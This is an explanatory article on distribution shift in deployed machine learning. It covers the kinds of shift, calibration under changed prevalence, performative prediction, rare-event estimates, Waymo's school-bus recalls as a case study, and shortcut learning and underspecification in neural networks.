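# Distribution shift and edge cases in deployed machine learning: why models fail on inputs unlike their training data

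## What does it mean for an input to be unlike the training data?

Machine learning builds prediction rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. A hospital that wants to find cancers in scans, or a bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default, fits a model to past cases with known outcomes and applies it to new cases. The method depends on the new cases resembling the old ones, and often they do not. The hospital might buy a different scanner, the bank might start lending in another region, or ten years might go by. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It can greatly reduce accuracy while the model's outputs look as confident as before.

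Most of the terms for these differences come from statistics, and researchers use them so loosely that two papers on "concept shift" can be about different phenomena.

### What a test score promises

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input x, such as a scan or a loan application, with a recorded outcome y, such as cancer or no cancer. Statisticians call the measurements that make up x features or covariates, and the outcome a label. Training means searching a family of candidate functions for one, f, whose predictions f(x) lie close to the recorded outcomes. A loss function L puts a number on "close", for instance the squared difference (y − f(x))², and the training algorithm picks the f with the smallest average loss over the n examples:

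empirical risk = (1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

The developer cares about the true risk, which is the expected loss on cases that have not happened yet. Nobody can compute it because, as Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) point out in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, that would require having seen every possible patient. Developers therefore have to use the average loss over the available examples instead.

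Computed on the training examples, that average makes the model look much better than it is, because a flexible function can fit their quirks so closely that it fails on the next patient. To guard against this overfitting, developers hold some labelled data back. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the usual arrangement, in which developers fit the model's parameters on a training set, check for overfitting during training on a validation set, and leave a test set untouched until training is over. Many teams repeat the split several times at random, which is called cross-validation.

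However, a random split draws the training and test sets from the same distribution. The test score therefore estimates the error on further cases from the population that supplied the data. It doesn't guarantee similar error on any other population, and splitting the data more carefully can't show what that error would be.

Dockès and colleagues illustrate this with the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a million-dollar contest to predict from a CT scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The people in the dataset were smokers with no recent medical problems such as pneumonia. A winning model could do well on held-out scans from that dataset and still mistake another disease for cancer in an ordinary hospital. More data from the same source would not help. Testing on a second dataset from elsewhere is a better check, but only a partial one, because patients with severe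 symptoms may be hard to recruit everywhere, which would leave every dataset short of them.

### Which part of the distribution changed

The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of input and outcome. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define shift as any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. They took the term "dataset shift" from the first book on the subject, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. The definition covers everything and diagnoses nothing, so researchers break the joint distribution into factors. Probability theory allows two ways of doing it:

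p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(y|x) means the probability of outcome y given input x. The upper line describes drawing a person and then their outcome, while the lower line describes drawing an outcome and then a person who has it. Each of the classic shifts changes one of these factors.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, uses the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk for a person with given habits. In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes rarer, but the patients who have it look the same as before. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes for reasons other than a new mix of outcomes. For example, two people with identical demographic records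 may have different chances of holding a job because they live in different states.

The qualification about the mix of outcomes is needed because label shift also changes p(y|x). Bayes' rule gives p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x), so when a disease becomes rarer, the same symptoms imply a lower probability of having it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) works through such consequences, which the literature often doesn't discuss. It also shows that the categories can overlap. If the two classes occupy entirely separate ranges of x, a change in their proportions changes p(x) but not p(x|y) or p(y|x), which satisfies the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift.

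The choice of factorisation depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Moreno-Torres and colleagues contrast card fraud, where a user's behaviour determines the label, with diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms. In their scheme, covariate shift occurs only in problems like fraud, and label shift only in problems like diagnosis. The causal direction can be hard to determine. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin lesion photographs, where a biopsy result reflects the disease that caused the lesion's appearance, whereas a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" is caused by the image. They suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label.

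Storkey argues that covariate shift is harmless if the model has p(y|x) right everywhere. A straight line fitted to curved data does not meet this condition. It fits tolerably where the training inputs were dense, but its errors grow as inputs move along the curve away from that region, even though the curve itself has not changed.

Real shifts rarely change only one factor. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts in which both change, as rarer and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". The claim about rarity has not held up well. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, assume that real shifts mix changes in p(x) with changes in p(y|x). Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, studies a family of shifts that arises when label shift and covariate shift occur one after the other, partly because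 critics had found each assumption too narrow on its own.

### New classes, and a tangle of names

Under semantic shift, unlike in the cases so far, some inputs belong to none of the classes in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane, so both of its possible answers are wrong. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as separate axes for this reason. A model with no bicycle class should decline to label a bicycle, but a familiar object photographed at night still has a correct label, though the model may not find it.

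Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and in-distribution if it comes from the same one. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, say the term OOD is too loose. They distinguish four types of OOD data and warn that people may believe they have made progress on all four when their result holds only in limited cases.

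Researchers use the names of the individual shifts even less consistently. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use "concept shift" for the arrival of new classes, such as a fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call much the same thing "semantic (label) shift", which also gives "label shift" a second meaning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines semantic shift as any change in the distribution of labels and concept shift as a redefinition of a label as knowledge advances. Definitions of covariate shift conflict too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012), who tried to standardize the terms, cite a definition by Cieslak and Chawla in which p(y|x) changes, whereas other authors hold it fixed. Keeping "concept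 shift" for a changed relation between inputs and labels and "semantic shift" for new classes at least separates two problems that need different responses.

Unclear class definitions can also spoil an experiment. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a benchmark of documents sorted by type. Researchers had tested classifiers on supposedly unknown types of document, such as receipts and business cards, but the benchmark already included receipts in its "budget" category and business cards in its "resume" category. The benchmark's creators had never published definitions of the categories, so the researchers had no way to know that some of their unfamiliar data belonged to familiar classes.

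### One odd input, or a different population

"The model has never seen anything like this" can describe three quite different situations.

An input may be unlike the training data simply because it is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of a hospital's patients has an unusual anatomy. A training set of 5,000 patients drawn at random from that hospital has about a 61% chance of including none of them. Such a patient is an edge case, but the distribution has not shifted. Li and colleagues similarly note that outliers may come from sparsely populated regions of the training distribution.

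An input may also lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs that have any chance of occurring under it. If a study of heart failure enrolled only men, then women are outside its support. When a dataset contains too few women, an analyst can give each of them more weight, but as Dockès and colleagues observe, no weighting turns an all-male dataset into a mixed one.

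In the remaining case, the population changes but no single input has to look unusual. Suppose the training measurements follow a bell curve centered on zero, and the new measurements are all almost exactly zero. Each new value falls where the training data were densest, so only someone looking at the whole batch would notice that it came from a different population.

These situations can all contribute to one drop in accuracy. Cai and colleagues consider a model that predicts employment from demographic data, trained on West Virginia (W) and used on Maryland (M), where accuracy falls from 70% to 61%. Write A(M, W) for the model's average loss on people distributed as in Maryland whose employment follows West Virginia's pattern, and let S be a shared population made up of the kinds of people common in both states. Then:

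A(M, M) − A(W, W) = (A(S, W) − A(W, W)) + (A(S, M) − A(S, W)) + (A(M, M) − A(S, M))

The first bracket is large if Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia. The second isolates concept shift by comparing the two states' employment patterns among the same kinds of people. The third is large if the model does badly on groups that West Virginia has few or none of. The method uses a shared population because employment patterns can't be compared for a kind of person who exists in only one of the states. It is limited because it puts rare and entirely absent groups in the same bracket, and Cai and colleagues concede that the division between the first and third brackets is somewhat arbitrary.

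### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

Accuracy is a crude measure for a model that outputs probabilities. Such a model can rank people well and still get the probabilities wrong, and some shifts worsen only the ranking or only the probabilities.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one. It depends only on how the scores are ranked, so halving every score would not change it. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sick patient scores higher in five of the six sick–healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers also use AUROC to evaluate methods for flagging OOD inputs.

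Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the disease. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* describes the standard plot, which divides patients into ten groups by predicted risk and shows each group's average prediction against the share who had the event. A well-calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. The intercept and slope of a straight line fitted from predicted to actual log-odds summarize calibration, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Ideally the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. A negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk, and a slope below 1 means that its predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

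*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that researchers built on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres and others tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The AUROC there was 0.69, the intercept −1.04 and the slope 0.63. A predicted risk of 50% has log-odds of zero, so the slope has no effect at that point, and the intercept implies an actual risk of about 26%. The disease was more common in Innsbruck (44% of patients, against 31% in the original data), which by itself should have made the predictions too low. Something other than prevalence must have differed, or the model was miscalibrated from the start. A poor slope does not prove a shift either. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* reports slopes between 0.37 and 0.85 for four COVID-19 models in low- and middle-income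 countries, but overfitting can also produce slopes like these.

Calibration matters most when a decision depends on whether the predicted probability passes a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients, with nearly identical AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. If treatment starts at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would mean choosing Framingham, which overestimates risk.

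### The same test among fewer sick people

Label shift shows most cleanly how a model can stay the same while its results change meaning. Take a test with 90% sensitivity, so that it is positive for 90% of people with the disease, and 90% specificity, so that it is negative for 90% of people without it. Give it to 1,000 people in two places:

| Prevalence | Sick | Healthy | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
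|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 990 | 9 | 99 | about 8% |

A doctor who has learned from the first population that half of all positive results are true will see eleven false positives for every true positive in the second. The proportion of sick people differs, but the test and the characteristics of sick and healthy people are the same. González and colleagues note that the true and false positive rates carry over to the new population because p(x|y) is unchanged. The AUROC carries over for the same reason.

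The fall in prevalence from 10% to 1% breaks calibration by an amount that can be calculated. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so starting odds of 1 to 9 (10% prevalence) become even, while starting odds of 1 to 99 (1% prevalence) become 1 to 11. For a model that outputs probabilities, the same fall divides every patient's true odds by 11, whatever their symptoms, or equivalently subtracts 2.40 from the log-odds. If the model was well calibrated before, its calibration slope stays at 1 and its intercept moves from 0 to −2.40. Knowing the new prevalence would be enough to correct every prediction, but it would not be enough under concept shift.

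Prevalence can differ far more than this. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD. If the hypothetical 90% test were used on the iCAD cases, a positive result would almost always be right, but about 45 of the 46 or 47 patients with a negative result would have cancer. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. All five kinds of shift in a list by Castro and colleagues were relevant to the comparison.

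## How do such inputs arise once a system is in use?

Some mismatches between the training data and the inputs a deployed system receives exist from the first day, because the developer collected the data somewhere else or kept only part of it. Others develop later, when the world changes, someone replaces a sensor, or people learn how the model behaves. The cause of a mismatch often shows which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) has changed.

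### New places and later times

Moving a model to a new place usually changes several things at once. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ. Extra rain in the camera images is covariate shift, because it changes how a pedestrian looks but not the correct label. Driving on the left causes concept shift, because a car travelling ahead on the right-hand side of the road is on the correct side in America but the wrong side in Britain. Semantic shift can also occur, for example when a sign detector built for the European market encounters a Chinese traffic sign that matches none of its classes.

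The population can also change while the place stays the same. *Shifts* (2021), a benchmark drawn largely from the services of the Russian technology company Yandex, tests translation systems on Reddit posts, which are usually less formal than newspaper writing.

Shifts also arise as conditions change over time. Tamang and colleagues describe models that forecast electricity demand from the hour, temperature and humidity, but fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. A warmer climate mostly causes covariate shift by making very hot afternoons more common, while solar panels cause concept shift because they change the correct forecast for the same hot afternoon.

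Suppose that on such an afternoon a house draws 3 kilowatts from the grid, or 1 kilowatt if it has solar panels. While 10% of houses have panels, the average is 2.8 kilowatts. Once half of them do, it is 2.0, but the old model still forecasts 2.8, which is 40% too much. Neither kind of house behaves differently from before. What changed is the mix of houses, which the model has no data on. With z standing for an unrecorded variable such as solar panels:

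p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, z) · p(z|x), summed over the values of z

If a dataset doesn't record a variable z, such as the presence of solar panels, a change in p(z|x) changes p(y|x) even if p(y|x, z) stays fixed. This counts as concept shift, but if the dataset included z, the same change would be a covariate shift. The type of shift therefore depends partly on which variables the dataset records.

### Changed instruments and filtered records

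A model's inputs can also change when the world does not. The review of autonomous systems lists causes of covariate shift such as cameras that start to produce blurred images, sensor mountings that wear out and vibrate, and a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. The term fits mild blurring, but the unit error is better described as concept shift because the model receives only a number, and a reading of 30 that used to mean just below freezing now means a hot day. A reading of 30 also looks normal in either unit. Hospital models have a related problem when test results arrive late or not at all.

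Filtering does its damage before training starts. Let "kept" mean that a case made it into the training data. Then Bayes' rule gives:

p(y|x, kept) = p(y|x) · p(kept|x, y) / p(kept|x)

If the filter depended only on x, the two probabilities of being kept are equal and cancel, so the training data still has the right relation between input and outcome. The result is covariate shift, or missing support if the filter removed some kinds of input completely. If the filter was also related to y in a way x doesn't capture, the training data contains a false relation, and collecting more data through the same filter will reproduce it.

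Suppose 1,000 emails contain a certain phrase and 900 of them are spam. An old filter blocks 95% of that spam by recognizing the senders, and it blocks no legitimate mail. That leaves 45 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones. A new model that reads only the text and trains on the surviving mail will learn that 31% of emails with the phrase are spam. If it replaces the old filter, 90% of the emails it receives with that phrase will be spam. Lenders have a version of this problem called selective labels, because they find out whether a loan would be repaid only if they grant it.

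People also filter data for innocent reasons. Tamang and colleagues give the example of someone who discards illegible characters while building a handwriting dataset. This removes hard cases, and because some characters are illegible more often than others, it also changes the class proportions. Some driving situations are too dangerous or expensive to record on purpose.

### People who respond to the model

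Predictions can change what they predict. If a navigation app announces that a bypass is clear, drivers take the bypass, and it fills up. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this effect its name and a mathematical treatment. A prediction is performative if using it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises while that model is in use. The quantity to minimize is then the

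performative risk = expected loss of model θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

In ordinary supervised learning, the data distribution does not depend on the model's parameters θ. When a deployed model does influence the data, each new version changes the distribution and so becomes somewhat inaccurate. The developer then retrains it, which changes the distribution again. This process may settle at what Perdomo and colleagues call a performatively stable point, where the model is the best one for the distribution it produces.

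A simplified version of the bypass shows when this happens. The model is a single number, θ, which forecasts the travel time in minutes. Shorter forecasts attract more drivers, so the actual average time is 40 − 0.5θ. A forecast of 20 minutes produces a journey of 30. Retraining on that gives a forecast of 30, which deters drivers and produces a journey of 25. Further retraining produces journeys of 27.5 and then 26.25, and the forecasts settle at about 26.7. If drivers react three times as strongly, so that the actual time is 40 − 1.5θ, the forecasts go from 20 to 10 to 25 to 2.5, and the swings keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data responds weakly enough to changes in the model. For squared error in this example, "weakly enough" means that changing the forecast by one minute changes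 the actual time by less than one minute.

A stable model may not be the most accurate one, because a different model might lead to a distribution that is easier to predict. Retraining will not necessarily find that model.

The type of shift depends on what people change. The bypass example is concept shift, because the same road at the same hour now has a different travel time. Spammers who reword their messages change the inputs typical of spam, and job applicants who write their applications with AI similarly change the inputs to hiring models. Testing on older data can't reveal the problem in any of these cases, because nobody was reacting to the model when that data was collected.

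### Which causes matter most

The available studies are narrower in scope, and nobody appears to have measured how much of the accuracy lost in deployed systems comes from each of these causes.

In *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a testbed called WhyShift from naturally occurring shifts in five tabular datasets, meaning data in rows and columns such as census records. The most common shifts were changes in p(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the input. They ran 60,000 configurations of methods on the testbed, including methods for unbalanced data and methods that train a model for the worst case within a range of possible distributions. Earlier benchmarks had mostly concerned covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs, and a method that handles one kind of shift may do nothing for the other.

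A newer study, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), examines 7,650 shifts between places, taken from three American datasets on subjects such as income. It attributes the prevalence of concept shift in tables to missing variables and hidden confounders, as in the solar panel example. Covariate shift is more common in computer vision because people label pictures consistently. A photograph of a dog contains nearly everything needed to label it a dog, while a row of census data leaves out most of what determines a person's income. Because the study only compares places, it doesn't show whether concept shift is equally common over time.

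The main attempt to measure the effect of time is older. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, used historical data to imitate deployment. They took 32 datasets covering flight delays at 15 American airports, the prices of 11 stocks, delays at four outpatient clinics, and the weather in Basel. On each they tried four standard types of model: linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. They ran 20,000 simulations, in each of which they picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the preceding year, and compared its mean squared error (MSE) after a further dT days with its error at the start:

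relative error = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

Performance got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset tested. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors widened, which an average would not show. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year, while linear regression stayed accurate.

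A trained model is a fixed function, so its expected error can change only if the distribution of cases changes. Vela and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome, but slow changes could remain, as could changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Their results do show that the same drift can badly degrade one model but not another. For instance, a random forest forecasts by averaging past outcomes, so it can never predict a stock price above the highest one in its training year, whereas a linear model can.

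The 91% figure is good evidence that models commonly get worse over time, even without an obvious upheaval. But it counts how many combinations got worse, not by how much, and flight delays and stock prices make up 26 of the 32 datasets, so it doesn't give a rate of decline that would apply to other fields.

### Why edge cases outlast large datasets

Unfamiliar inputs would keep arriving even if nothing changed, because some events are too rare to be well represented in training data. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, had several such cases in 2026. In May it told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, even though the software had detected the possible flood (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*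 (2026), from June, describes cars driving at speed into freeway construction zones, either because the software failed to recognize the zones or because it gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

Two more recalls followed in November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control. They came days after California barred the cars from its freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488 and describes the second fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

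How many surprises remain after a great deal of driving? The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing. Sort the n events recorded so far into types, and let N₁ be the number of types that have occurred exactly once. Then:

chance that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / n

We can see why by removing one event from the record and checking whether another of its type remains. None does if its type occurred only once, which is true of N₁ of the n events. So N₁/n is the share of events that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

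If 400 types of event each appear once in a record of 100,000 events, an estimated 0.4% of later events will be of types not in the record. For a model trained only on that record, this means about 4,000 events of unfamiliar types in the next million, though some of the 4,000 will resemble one another. More data often lowers this rate slowly, because a longer record also contains more types seen only once. If a million events contained 2,000 such types, the estimate would be 0.2%, so ten times the data would only have halved the rate.

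The estimate assumes that events are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It also depends on how finely someone sorts the events into types. A mattress on the road is a new type if the categories include "mattress", but not if the narrowest category is "obstacle". The estimate doesn't measure harm, since a system may handle most new situations well.

The rule of three gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate of a system that has had no failures in n trials. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The failure rate is therefore at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For example, 100,000 events without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 30 per million. Showing that failures occur less than once in a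 million events would take about 3 million events without one.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, and that someone would have noticed any failure. Expanding to a snowy city breaks the assumption of a constant failure rate, and so does a software update. Companies update their software often, and strictly speaking, every release restarts the count unless the company can show that the change did not affect the behaviour in question.

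### Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

A long-running problem at Waymo shows how hard it can be to trace a failure to its cause. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. In the recall notice it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo identified this as the first known case.

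The notice describes an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo's cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated August 20, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus it had stopped for, and the car drove on to clear the road.

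The software changed, not the buses, so this does not look like a classic distribution shift, though there might still be one inside the system. If Waymo had used the old predictions to tune the feature that handles giving way, the new predictions would be unfamiliar inputs to that feature, much like readings from a replaced sensor. The notice doesn't describe the feature in enough detail to tell.

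Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the fault that month, and the company installed a fix between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The formal recall, filed on December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

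In its letter of November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin's school district (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had assured the district on November 5 that software updates were in place, and in one of those a student was still in the road. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17. By late January, however, the district had documented 23 violations, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the December recall.

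On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

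The recall notice describes a different failure, in which the software wrongly calculated that the car was blocking a bus. In January the car waited until a person gave it a wrong answer, and correcting the software's priorities would not have prevented that.

It is unknown whether training data played any part. Waymo left the field for the defect's cause blank in its recall notice and did not mention training data. The question to the remote worker could mean that the software had trouble reading the bus's lights, perhaps because it had learned from too few examples, but it could equally have been a routine check. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). That would fit a gap in the training data, though companies also collect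 such data for testing. The Safety Board had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry (a recall query) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not found that the fix failed, but it will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

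Waymo replied that it had "received no citations since March", according to a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation usually requires a camera. The safety researcher Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded incidents are probably a small part of the total, because buses in many places carry no enforcement cameras. The rule of three could turn a clean record into an upper limit on the failure rate, but it requires the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, which can't be found from a count of citations. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

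## Why do models fail on unfamiliar inputs, and why do they stay confident?

Training picks a function with a low average loss on the training examples. Inputs absent from those examples don't affect the average, so the training objective doesn't constrain what the function outputs for them. Suppose all of a model's training inputs and held-out test inputs lie between 0 and 1. Adding 1,000 to its output for every input above 2 would change neither the training loss nor the test score.

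How the model handles other inputs depends on the assumptions built into the method, which researchers call its inductive bias. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trace this bias to the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimization procedure. None of these guarantees that the model will rely on the features its developers intended.

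### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but not in the setting where the model is used. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use the shapes' location instead of their appearance, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

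At least three rules would have worked on the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set with the same layout can't show which rule a network uses. The network in the demonstration was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel, so it could rely on position. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole picture and could not have used position this way.

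Real datasets have the same problem. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Some chest X-ray models have learned to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. Collecting more photographs doesn't necessarily help, because most cows in the larger collection will be standing on grass too.

Networks also tend to learn an easy feature and stop there. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If a network can reach p = 0.99 by detecting grass, its loss is about 0.01, so learning the shape of a cow would barely reduce it. Geirhos and colleagues add that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, is itself biased towards simple functions.

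### A marker that stops working

Even a well-trained model can rely on shortcuts. Suppose a model has to detect a disease that half of the patients have, using two features. The first is a true sign of the disease and is right 80% of the time. The second is a marker of the site where the scan was taken, and it is right 95% of the time in the training data because one site treats most of the sick patients. The two features are independent among patients with the disease and among patients without it.

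The best classifier combines the sign and the marker by multiplying their odds, which are 0.8/0.2 = 4 to 1 for the sign and 0.95/0.05 = 19 to 1 for the marker. If the two agree, the combined odds are 4 × 19 = 76 to 1, a confidence of 98.7%. If they disagree, the odds are 19/4 = 4.75 to 1 in favour of the marker, a confidence of 82.6%. The classifier therefore always follows the marker and is right 95% of the time.

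Now a new hospital starts using the model, and there the marker is right only 50% of the time, while the sign works as before:

| | Share of cases in training | Share of cases in use | Reported confidence | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features agree | 77% | 50% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 80% |
| Features disagree | 23% | 50% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 20% |

Overall accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, no better than chance, but average confidence falls only from 95% to 90.7%. The reported probabilities were perfectly calibrated in training but are now wrong because the same combination of features implies a different probability of disease, which makes this a concept shift.

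More data from the original sites would not have prevented the failure, since this classifier is already the most accurate one possible for those sites. A model that used only the sign would be right 80% of the time in both places, but it would score 15 percentage points lower on an ordinary test with data from the original sites. To prefer it, a developer would have to know that the marker will stop working, and the training data doesn't contain that information.

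### Equal scores, different models

Suppose instead that the sign is also right 95% of the time. A model that follows the sign then has the same test accuracy as one that follows the marker, and combining the two features would not improve it. At the new hospital, one of these models stays at 95% while the other falls to 50%.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The model the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that set the network's initial weights.

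One of their examples is a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns: the transmission rate β, and the average number of days D for which a person is infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The forecasts for the peak are very different. If R = βD is the number of people whom each early case infects, then:

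largest share of the population infected at once = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

This is 30% of the population with R = 3 and less than 5% with R = 1.4. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, its forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting started.

They found the same problem in much larger models. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the copies were almost equally good, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about half a point apart on ordinary images and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Among these copies,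 accuracy on ordinary images was little help in predicting which would be most accurate on pixelated ones, although across different types of model, higher accuracy before a shift often goes with higher accuracy after it.

Underspecification explains the spread in that experiment, but not the 56-point fall in the average, which affected every copy. D'Amour and colleagues argue that changing only the seed understates the problem, because developers make many other arbitrary choices. In another experiment, they built 1,000 simple linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic data, each with a different choice among near-duplicate genetic variants. All did about equally well on British test data, but their ranking there was only weakly related to their ranking on people from other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

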